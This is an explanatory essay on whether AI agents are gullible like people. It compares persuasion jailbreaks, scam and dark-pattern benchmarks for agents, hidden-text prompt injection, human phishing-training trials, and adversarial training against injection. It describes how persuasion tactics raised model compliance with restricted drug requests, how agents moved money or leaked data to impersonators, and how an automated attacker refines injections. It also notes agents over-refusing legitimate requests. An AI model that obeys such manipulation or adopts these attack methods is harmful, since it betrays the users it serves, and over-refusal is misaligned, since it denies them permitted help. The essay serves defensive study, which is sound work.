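If models are gullible in a human way, techniques that persuade people should also work on them. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven persuasion techniques from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, and compared each persuasive request with a control version. In one pair, the user claimed that either Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer, or Jim Smith, who knew nothing about AI, had promised the model would help. Using Ng's name instead of Smith's raised compliance with the insult request from 32% to 72%. Over the whole experiment, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

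The researchers now call that study preliminary. Its successor, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. The researchers dropped the insult and asked only about six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, technique and prompt version, or 126,000 in all. The techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a technique, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

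| Technique | Example of the persuasive version | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The model's "sister" asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Many students are said to look for the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | Marie Curie asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | The system is about to shut down | 54% | 63% |
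| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has copied out notes for the model by hand | 24% | 31% |

The effect is smaller than in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study used an older model without reasoning and included an easier request. Some models identified the tactics, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and colleagues don't know why persuasion works, but they suggest that models learn from human text in which people defer to experts and favour their relatives, and then from human raters who reward agreeable answers. Dan Shapiro, a co-author, told GeekWire that models behave more like people than code.

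The experiments show that social cues change what models do, but they are weaker evidence about gullibility because they tested jailbreaking, not whether a stranger can turn an agent against its user. The largest effect came from having the model answer a similar question first, and this may work for a different reason in models than in people, even though the behaviour is the same. Psychologists usually say that people who have agreed to a small request want to appear consistent. A model that has just answered a similar question has an example of an answer in its input, and because it was trained to continue text, it may simply continue the pattern.

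### Agents facing scams

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Agents had access to a simulated user's payment apps, messages, contacts and password manager. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, could only send messages, often posing as a relative or colleague, and typically began with a small request and worked up to larger ones. An attack succeeded if the agent moved money or gave away sensitive information. On the 160 tasks in Chinese, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6, the most resistant of 11 models, and 84.3% of the time against the small model Qwen3-8B. In English, where GPT-6 wasn't tested, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

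The agents seldom checked what the attacker told them. On the Chinese tasks, they verified an average of about 14.5% of the claims they should have checked, and no model verified as many as a third. In the easier tasks, a call to a family member would have exposed the lie, so the failure to check was gullibility rather than ignorance by the definition above. Ignorance also mattered, because attacks succeeded much more often in tasks where the agent had nobody to ask.

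A safety instruction cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but the model also wrongly refused more legitimate requests from real contacts, 55% with the instruction compared with 45% without it. A model that refuses about half of all honest requests isn't gullible, but it is a poor assistant. Other models had the opposite fault and carried out nearly every legitimate request without checking any of them.

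He and colleagues then added explicit injected commands to the same scams, which tests OpenAI's view that prompt injection is a kind of social engineering. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% to 68.8%, and was still 45.0% with the safety instruction. Against Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the crude commands made the model more suspicious. The researchers conclude that resisting scams and resisting injection are independent abilities. That is too strong, since the four models most vulnerable to the plain scams were also the four most vulnerable to the combined attacks, although some overlap is inevitable because both contain the scam. Still, testing an agent only against injected commands doesn't show that it can resist scams.

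Phishing tests can also make agents look safer than they are. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) showed six agents phishing emails from public collections, many of them dating from the 2000s, and the agents caught every one. The researchers then used each agent's reactions to improve new emails, which contained persuasion but no injected commands. Four of the six agents did much worse, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well as before. Across 180 trials, the agents missed 51 of the adapted emails and complied with 21, so they often failed to recognise a scam but still didn't do what it asked. Agents tended to handle emails more safely when the emails used urgency or displays of authority, which people learn to treat as warning signs. This differs from what Meincke and colleagues found, and the difference suggests that techniques that work on people are a poor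 guide to what will work on a given agent.

### Shops that steer

Researchers can compare language models with people by giving both the same tasks on websites with manipulative designs, often called dark patterns. Typical examples are insurance already added to the basket, a misleading countdown, and a hard-to-find "no" button.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 700 tasks containing such designs. The designs steered most of the agents about 70% of the time or more, and people 31% of the time. Agents were steered more often when they used larger models or more reasoning, and the researchers suspected that strong instruction-following was the cause. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, inserted similar tricks into 55 real shopping and service websites and found that people and agents had much the same weaknesses. Both the 29 participants and the five agents avoided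 preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time.

The two benchmarks' results differ most on fake signs of popularity. In *DECEPTICON* these worked on agents between 60% and 94% of the time, while in *SusBench* both agents and people avoided them more than 85% of the time, probably because the researchers built the tricks differently. Neither benchmark can therefore establish how gullible agents are in general compared with people.

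Newer models have reversed one of the 2025 findings. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had agents shop for the product that was best for the user by a clear standard, in simulated shops with and without sponsored listings, late fees and similar tactics. Agents from five model families bought the right product 78.6% of the time in neutral shops and 17.3% in shops that steered them, but more capable models did better. With little reasoning, GPT-5 never chose correctly in one of the steering shops, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 51.7% of the time, and 90.0% with more reasoning.

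Even that model failed every time when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products. It stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something acceptable. Its score rose from zero to 80% with a procedure that made it establish exactly what the user wanted before browsing and verify its choice before buying. Much of this is poor searching rather than gullibility, because a shop can list its favourites first without lying.

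People and AI agents can fail in similar ways for different reasons. According to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people fell for manipulative designs through habit and mental shortcuts, while agents focused so narrowly on finishing the task that they failed to protect the user. When agents did avoid a trick, it was often because the shortest route to the goal happened to bypass it. Advice to slow down and think might help a hurried person, but an agent of this kind needs to treat protecting the user as part of the task.

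### Hidden text and the plausible email

AI systems least resemble gullible people when the attacker uses hidden text. Fortune (2025) describes web pages with commands that an AI system can read but people can't see, and so can't fall for. A recruiter who noticed the white text in the CV wouldn't be tempted to obey it, and might well reject the application.

Treating the problem as a bug works well for hidden text. A specification can require that the tool read only what a person can see, and engineers can test for that. Sending the model a picture of the page wouldn't be enough, since Goodside's off-white text was already in a picture, so the tool would need a rule about how much contrast counts as visible. Even a perfect rule would only force the attacker to write in the open, where a person might notice the command but the model might still obey it.

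A plausible work email that falsely claims a refund was approved is much closer to ordinary deception. A new employee might also pay the refund, because nothing in the message prompts doubt, in Levine's terms. Only a fact from outside the message would expose the lie, so it makes sense to describe the failure as susceptibility.

OpenAI's restructuring email falls between these cases. Its list of chores could fool a busy person in human resources, and phishing trials show that people fall for emails of this sort. But it also includes the claim that "your assistant tool has full authorization" to process employee profiles. A person might find that claim odd, while to an agent it looks like permission from someone entitled to give it. So language models do have something that deserves to be called gullibility, since they act on false claims they could have checked. They can also lose track of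 whose orders they are following, which is a cruder weakness, and calling that gullibility too makes it sound more human than it is.

### Where the likeness ends

The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. Five differences between models and people are relevant to that objection, but only some of them support it.

One message can work on every copy of a model. A fraudster who has fooled one bank clerk has to start again with the next, but millions of people may use the same version of an agent, with the same weakness. Software vulnerabilities spread this way too, which supports treating gullibility as a bug, at least when deciding how urgently a vendor should respond. The same attack can also work on agents from different companies. Tan and colleagues wrote one general recipe for phishing emails and tested it on nine agents they hadn't used to develop it. Four of them recognised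 fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The researchers nonetheless decided against reporting the problem privately to each developer, because it was not "a single patchable vulnerability".

Attackers can also retry with little effort. A colleague who has refused a strange request three times will probably be suspicious of the fourth, but an agent that keeps no record of earlier attempts treats each one as the first. An attacker can often practice on their own account before approaching a victim. If an attack has a 1% chance of success and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A failure rate that an employer might accept in staff can therefore be far too high in an agent. This strengthens the case for treating gullibility as a bug to be fixed completely or, where no such fix exists, for limiting what the agent can do.

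A model doesn't tire, so it can read the five-hundredth email of the day as carefully as the first. This slightly favours treating gullibility as a bug, because engineers can rerun a failure under the same conditions and study it, although the model's answers vary from run to run. Long conversations can still weaken its resistance. In *SEA*, many of the scams began with small payments, which made larger ones more likely, apparently because the agents judged each request separately and never considered the running total.

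An agent may lack context that a colleague has, such as whether anyone discussed a restructuring at Thursday's meeting. This favours the susceptibility framing, because no change to the model can supply a fact it has no access to. A company can give the agent the calendar and the contact list, but then a successful attacker can reach those too. Access alone also isn't enough, because the agents in *SEA* had the means to check a claim and didn't use them.

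The last difference is that a developer can retrain a model. When OpenAI's automated attacker found new ways to mislead the Atlas browser agent, the company trained a new version on those attacks and sent it to every Atlas user. An employer can't do that with staff, because people have to learn one at a time and may forget. The update reaches everyone at once, as a software patch does, which favours treating gullibility as a bug. But retraining only makes a model less likely to obey the next attacker, whereas a patched database treats every surname as data. OpenAI said it would have to keep finding attacks and training against them.

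## What phishing-training studies found in people

Employers have spent about two decades teaching staff to recognise phishing, and several large trials have tested whether the teaching helps. The usual method is embedded phishing training, in which an employer sends its staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email and anyone who clicks the link immediately sees a lesson. The theory is that people learn best right after a mistake. Specialist companies sell these programmes, and many employers buy them partly to satisfy regulators or insurers.

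### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The most detailed of these trials took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre in California. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the results for 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Each month for eight months, employees received one fake phishing email from a set of ten. Anyone who clicked the link failed that month's test.

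The medical centre randomly assigned its employees to five groups of just under 4,000 each. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Each lesson came in a general version and a version based on the email that had just fooled the employee.

Averaged over the ten emails, 12.04% of trained employees clicked, compared with 13.76% of the control group. This difference of 1.7 percentage points was statistically significant, so it probably wasn't due to chance, but it means training prevents about one click for every 60 phishing emails. The click rate depended far more on which email was sent than on whether employees had been trained.

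| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Trained groups (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Shared OneDrive file | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
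| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across all employees, the failure rate ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook email to 30.8% for the one about holidays. Emails on similar subjects could have very different failure rates. Only 7.6% of employees failed the one about enrolling for benefits. None of the four lesson formats was consistently best.

The effect was small partly because only people in the trained groups who clicked were shown a lesson, typically about 10% of recipients in a given month. People who didn't click got no lesson, but avoiding one email was a poor sign that they would avoid the next, and hundreds of employees failed the eighth test after passing the first seven.

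Staff also had to take an annual online security course, with videos and quizzes largely about phishing and similar tricks. Due dates were spread across the year, so Ho and colleagues could compare people who had just finished the course with people who had finished it long before. Recent finishers didn't do significantly better, even than people who had last taken the course more than a year earlier. Earlier research had found that the benefits of such courses fade within months, which should have given recent finishers an advantage. The comparison can't show how a workforce that had never taken the course would behave, because everyone had to take it.

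A more basic problem was that employees rarely finished the embedded lessons. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. They completed first lessons about as often as later ones, so they weren't just tired of repetition. In one earlier laboratory study, by contrast, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. This difference in time probably explains much of the gap between encouraging laboratory results and disappointing ones at work.

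The most hopeful result was that employees who had completed at least one interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than employees who were offered the same kind of lesson and never finished it. (The odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing.) The exercises may have taught them something, or they may have had no effect and conscientious people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to read their email carefully.

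Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but allow for the second. They point out that people who finished a page of advice did no better than people who didn't, although conscientiousness should have helped there too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because finishing the interactive exercise was a stricter test of conscientiousness. The exercise required an answer to every question, whereas employees could complete the page of advice by scrolling down and pressing a button. The medical centre could randomise only which lesson employees were offered, not who finished it.

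### How much repeat clickers matter

Security staff often talk about "repeat clickers", a small group who fall for one test after another. The San Diego figures give a rough idea of how much they matter.

The average failure rate across the ten emails, weighted by the number of recipients, was 12.7%. If every employee had the same 12.7% chance of clicking on every email, whatever they had done before, the chance of avoiding eight in a row would be 0.873^8, or about 34%. About 66% of staff would therefore fail at least once. Some employees missed a month or more, so the average number of emails was nearer 7.5, which lowers the prediction to about 64%, compared with the 56% who actually failed at least once.

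If the same number of clicks came from fewer people than predicted, some of them must have clicked more often. If all employees had been equally likely to fail, about 1% would have failed four or more tests, but 3.5% did. Some people are therefore more likely to click than others, although part of the difference may be that some read more of their email.

But the repeat clickers, the 3.5% who failed at least four times, produced only about 15% of all the clicks. If the medical centre had stopped every one of them from clicking, about 85% of the failures would have remained, spread over more than half of the workforce.

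A person might click repeatedly because of something lasting, such as a job that involves opening many attachments, or because clicking once without consequences makes it easier to click again. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes using records from a large American university, which sent 17 fake phishing campaigns to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. After adjusting for differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, the researchers estimated that the click and the lesson that followed it together raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. On the lower estimate, lasting differences between people account for 85–90% of the apparent effect of clicking.

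The effect also depended on whether the next email used the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. By the method that gives the higher estimate, a click raised the chance of another by about 4 percentage points if the next email used none of the same cues, and by about 11 points if it used exactly the same ones. This fits poorly with the idea of a teachable moment, because the lesson seems to have helped least against the kind of email it had just discussed.

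The increase also varied with the design of the lesson. It nearly disappeared when a lesson dealt with emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious messages. It was slightly larger after lessons that showed the phishing email with its warning signs marked. These findings are suggestive at best, because there were only 17 campaigns and the lesson designs were not randomly assigned. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study has no comparison group of people who clicked and saw none.

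### Trials at other employers

In an earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked more often than the half without training, 3,593 times compared with 3,087. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, such as typing in a password, with 2,730 compared with 2,155.

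In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. This explanation is plausible, but only 151 employees completed the questionnaire, and not all of them had seen the page. The company let employees close the page unread, so the trial didn't test compulsory training.

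In a follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the training has an effect. Over six weeks, 4,554 employees received three fake phishing emails. Some of those who fell for one saw a training page. Others got only an email the next morning warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group was told nothing. Of the employees who fell for at least one email, 7.9% in the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got the warning.

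The warning worked about as well as the lesson, and was better at preventing clicks. Lain and colleagues conclude that training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists, and that its content adds little. Interviews supported this, since even employees who had failed repeatedly said the material told them nothing new. But the percentages represent only about ten people in the control group, one in the training group and two in the warning group. The warning also threatened a penalty and went to the employee's manager, so it was more than a reminder. Delaying the lesson until the next day made no difference, and a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email didn't make people safer.

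*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory training given before employees made any mistake. At an American financial technology company, 12,511 employees took either a video course with a quiz, the same course plus interactive exercises, or no course until the trial was over. Each then received one fake phishing email. The click rates were 10.6% after the videos, 10.4% after the videos and exercises, and 9.8% with no training. The differences were not significant.

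The study is less conclusive than its title suggests. The company needed nearly everyone to complete the year's training, so the control group had only 462 people, about 45 of whom clicked. With so few, training could have lowered the click rate by about 2 percentage points, raised it by 3.5, or had any effect in between, including the small benefit found in San Diego. Training may also have helped with the most convincing emails and done harm with the easy ones. Rozema and Davis report this pattern as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

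The researchers' clearest finding was that people clicked more often on phishing emails that were harder to detect. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard ones. The researchers rated difficulty with NIST's Phish Scale. Raters first count the cues that could give an email away, such as spelling errors, odd links, a poorly copied logo, or a familiar tactic like a deadline. Up to eight cues counts as few, and 15 or more as many. The raters then judge how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. For example, a false invoice is more convincing to someone who pays invoices. An email with few cues and a good fit is rated hard to detect.

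The click rate can therefore mislead managers who use it to judge their training. Rozema and Davis point out that a company that wants a rate of 2% can probably get it by sending easier tests.

In San Diego, training reduced clicks by 1.7 percentage points. In the first trial by Lain and colleagues, it raised them by about 0.9 points as a share of all emails sent, and at the financial company they were 0.7 points higher with training. These effects are small. In San Diego and at the financial company, the difference in clicks between easy and hard phishing emails was several times larger.

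### The case for training

Most published research is more favourable to training. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of security training in general, not just phishing. It measured the effect in standard deviations so that studies with different tests could be compared. The overall effect was 0.75, which is large and means that the average trained person did better than about 77% of untrained people.

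The effect size was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, but only 0.36 for behaviour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. That interval includes zero, so the studies don't show that training changes what people do, but they don't rule out a substantial benefit either. Training clearly teaches people about phishing, but someone who knows all the warning signs can still click on a message about holidays while hurrying to a meeting.

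The strongest recent claim for phishing training comes from Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025). For *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, they spent a year following more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European group of companies. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before going back to work, which addresses the objection that people close the lesson unread. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months. About 70% of those who fell for one email didn't fall for another.

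The study had no control group, so neither figure shows that the training worked. The emails ranged from one that fooled 36% of its recipients to two that fooled nobody, and different groups received different emails each month. A few more unconvincing emails towards the end of the year could have produced much of the decline. News reports about phishing, better email filters or familiarity with the tests could also have lowered the rate, and would have affected an untrained group too.

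The 70% figure is weak evidence of learning, because chance alone would produce a similar figure even if the lessons taught employees nothing. Employees received about ten emails each over the year, and 5.1% of all the emails succeeded. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of falling for each email and nobody learned anything, about 41% of employees would fall for at least one, and about 78% of those would fall for exactly one.

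Some standard statistical methods can mislead in the same way. Hydari and colleagues first tried a common one that compares each employee with their own average. It suggested that clicking on a phishing email, and seeing the lesson, made people 8.8 points less likely to click on the next one. This result is an artefact of the method. If someone clicked in two of ten tests, setting aside one of those clicks leaves one click in nine tests, which is below their average even if their behaviour hasn't changed. An employer who used this method would conclude that its training worked very well.

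One observation in the European study does support training. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce in the hiring season but accounted for about 25% of the successful attacks. They had been through fewer tests and lessons than their colleagues, but they also didn't yet know what a normal message from the personnel department looked like, which may explain the difference just as well.

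*A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods*, by Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, found that most studies report that training works, but most are not experiments, and many simply test the same people before and after training. Cybersecurity Dive's review of more than a dozen studies describes a 2019 study of a healthcare organisation that required extra training for employees who had clicked on at least five of 15 fake phishing emails. Those employees remained more likely to click than their colleagues.

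Supporters of training can fairly reply that clicks are the wrong measure. Clicking a link is often harmless, and at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 12.5% of emails led to a click, but only 3.0% of those that asked for a password got one. Training might also be worthwhile if it made people report attacks sooner, which Ho and colleagues didn't measure. The evidence that it does is thin so far. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an early summary of results from about 4,000 of the financial company's employees, attributed a 37% increase in reporting to interactive training. In the full trial, the reporting rate was 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% without any, a difference that was not significant.

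The debate over phishing training continues. In *Beyond the Click*, written for a professional magazine, Dawkins and Haney (2026) brought together three experts from universities and industry to debate why many programmes fail to change behaviour, how to measure success properly, and how organisations can become more resilient. Ho and colleagues leave open the possibility that very different teaching would work, such as live instruction about a person's own mistakes, if an employer could afford it.

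### Protection that doesn't depend on better judgement

The 2021 trial by Lain and colleagues also tested warnings, which are much simpler than lessons. For two thirds of the employees, the email program showed a message above each fake email saying it looked suspicious. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times. Equally large groups clicked 1,427 times with a short warning and 1,289 times with a detailed one, a fall of about two thirds. Warnings would probably work less well in real use, because in the trial they appeared only on fake emails, so employees could learn that a warning always meant the email was fake.

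A warning still leaves the decision to the reader, but a security key takes much of that decision away. The key is a small device, often plugged into a computer's USB port, that a person uses to sign in. When someone registers it with a website, the key creates a secret tied to that site's web address. At each later sign-in, the site sends a fresh challenge, the browser passes the site's address to the key, and the key uses the matching secret to respond. A criminal's copy of the sign-in page has a different address, so the key has no matching secret and can't give a response that the real site would accept.

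A person can therefore be completely fooled by the fake page and type in their password without letting the criminal in. A six-digit code from a text message is much weaker protection, because the victim can type it into the fake page and the criminal can enter it on the real one a few seconds later.

In July 2018, Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring staff to use security keys. The internet company Cloudflare had a more direct test in July 2022, when at least 76 of its employees received text messages with a link to a copy of its sign-in page. Three of them entered their passwords. The attackers were also ready to pass on six-digit codes, but they couldn't get in because Cloudflare used security keys. Rozema and Davis mention attacks from the same period, attributed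 to the group Scattered Spider, that compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations.

Neither company ran a controlled trial, and Google was reporting on its own success. The case for keys is still stronger than the case for training, because it doesn't rest on a trend in click rates. Three Cloudflare employees were fooled, but the accounts stayed safe for a reason engineers can explain and check. Ho and colleagues recommend the same approach, along with password managers that fill in a password only at the correct web address. They acknowledge that both can be inconvenient to use and run. People also lose their keys, and an attacker may then try to persuade the help desk to grant access without one.

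Employees can also protect each other by reporting suspicious emails, even if only some of them recognize an attack. The company in the 2021 trial added a button to its email program for this. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them very probably within five minutes. The security team could then delete the message from everyone else's inbox.

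The reports were useful despite many errors. About 68% concerned messages that really were malicious. Software sorted the reports first, so staff had to examine only 689 of the 7,191 made about real incoming email in 15 months, or about 1.5 a day. Employees didn't tire of reporting over that time. In the last five months, their reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns, comprising 28,830 emails.

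Reporting can protect most of the people a phishing campaign reaches, but often not the first person it fools, because reports come too late. At the financial company, Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 fake emails. The report came first for nine of them, typically by about half an hour. For the other eight, someone clicked first.

Neither defence does much against a single email that appears to come from the chief executive and asks an accountant for an urgent payment. The accountant doesn't have to sign in anywhere, and no colleague has received the same message. The 2021 trial was meant to include a fake request of this kind, but the company cancelled the request because it caused too much confusion among staff. A rule that a second person must approve large payments would help even if the accountant believed the email.

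## What training does to a model's susceptibility

A developer can change a model directly, by adjusting the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, whereas an employer can teach staff and hope they learn. Developers usually make a model more resistant to prompt injection through adversarial training, which means training it further on attacks that worked. Anthropic was doing this by October 2024, when it announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a model card quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, the company built its own test sets of injection attacks and "specifically trained on adversarial interactions". Such training needs many attacks, and people write them slowly, so developers now also use models to write them.

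### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI described its version in the December 2025 post about the Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model that improves by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and training makes the successful ones more likely. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker drafts an injection, such as an email for the user's inbox.
2. A simulator works out how the Atlas agent would behave if it came across the draft, and gives the attacker a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
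3. The attacker revises the draft in light of that record and tries again, several times, before it commits to a final attack.
4. The result of the final attack counts as a success or a failure, and the attacker learns from it.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that still beat the current version. The attacker then has a harder target.

The second step gives OpenAI an advantage over criminals, because OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning. A criminal whose email fails may learn only that it failed, while OpenAI's automated attacker can see where the agent became suspicious. Earlier automated tools mostly got a model to produce a particular phrase or make one wrong tool call. OpenAI says its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that didn't appear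 in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

OpenAI doesn't specify its training algorithm, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, explain how two published attackers of the same general kind learn. The attacker writes a group of candidate injections for one task. Each candidate scores 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares each candidate with its group:

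advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight candidates work, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, none did better than the others, so the attacker learns nothing from the round. This would happen often against a strong agent, which is probably one reason OpenAI gives its attacker more feedback than a pass or a fail.

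Training also has to score the agent. In one method that He and colleagues tested, the agent gets 1 only if it finishes the user's task without doing the attacker's, and some of its practice tasks contain no attack. An agent that stops work at the first odd sentence scores 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker. Without such a rule, the easiest way for the agent to resist every attack would be to do nothing.

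OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the other safeguards around the model. Its post doesn't give success rates from before and after the retraining, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how effective it is.

### How far the rates have fallen

Most of the published figures on prompt injection come from Anthropic. After the company released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, VentureBeat compared what the large developers had published on the subject. Anthropic had published tests of four kinds of use, including coding and web browsing. OpenAI had published one, which tested connections to outside services against known attacks, and Google had published none.

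Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives the clearest comparison between models. Its browser test has 129 scenarios that the models never saw in training. In each one, a professional tester attacks the agent while it works on a web task, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. The attacker gets ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic tested the models without added safeguards and again with "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. It tested some models both with and without extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before acting.

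| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.8% | 60 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, with thinking | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 4.3% | 15 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
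| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 1.0% | 7 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

With thinking enabled, nearly nine in ten of the attempts that worked on Opus 4.8 would have failed on Opus 5, which came out two months later. Adversarial training may not account for all of this very large improvement. Opus 5 is a different model, more capable in most respects, and Anthropic didn't test a version of it without the security training.

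The zeros in the last column mainly show the effect of auto mode's safeguards, although they led The Decoder to suggest that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers. Auto mode also brought Mythos 5 down to zero, and without it, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 almost as often as against Opus 4.8. In auto mode, detectors flag anything the agent reads that looks like an injected instruction, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. On Opus 4.8, auto mode cut the number of successful attempts from about 400 to one, a far bigger reduction than changing the model achieved. Opus 5's zeros are also uncertain, because if attacks could break 2% of all such scenarios, a sample of 129 would still contain no failures about 7% of the time.

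Not every developer's models improved much over the same period. On a shared benchmark that Anthropic also reports, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's later models have mostly kept the gains. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reported progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick, repetitive work. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. But it also reported that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages.

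Many people at work paste text into a chatbot. When someone pastes in a supplier's email and asks for a summary, the supplier's words arrive inside the user's message, labelled as the user's. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the card calls the model's handling of such text a regression from Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but reports that no figure for its size could be found. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, recommends marking pasted text so that the model can tell it from the user's own request.

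One possible explanation is that the model learned to rely more on the labels. A model that trusts text labelled as the user's and distrusts text from tools would be better at resisting instructions in web pages. It would be worse at resisting a stranger's instructions that the user pasted in, because those carry the user's label. Nothing Anthropic has published confirms or rules this out. If it is right, training gave Opus 5.5 a better rule for the most common case, not a general ability to recognise a stranger's instructions.

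Attack success rates from different tests can be misleading when read as a trend. In one browser test, Anthropic recorded a rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5. The summary *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives a rate of 80.41% against Opus 4.6 in another, and in the July test the rate was 31.5% against Opus 4.8. The first figure counts attempts, while the second seems to count scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once, since 80.41% matches 119 of 148. Resistance therefore probably didn't collapse and then partly recover.

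A perfect score can also become outdated. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had failed. By July, attacks on Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding test succeeded 7% of the time with thinking enabled and 17% without it. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacks had improved, and the published figures don't show which.

### Whether this looks like a patched bug

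When a vendor repairs a flaw in code that several products share, each product that takes the update gets the same repair. Anthropic's models don't follow this pattern. In the July browser test, the success rate against Mythos 5 was 32 times the rate against Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same company. And Mythos 5 hadn't simply missed its security training, because it did well in two other tests in the same document. One covered coding. The other covered computer use, in which the model operates a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking. These are the rates with thinking and without safeguards:

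| Model | Browser | Coding | Computer use |
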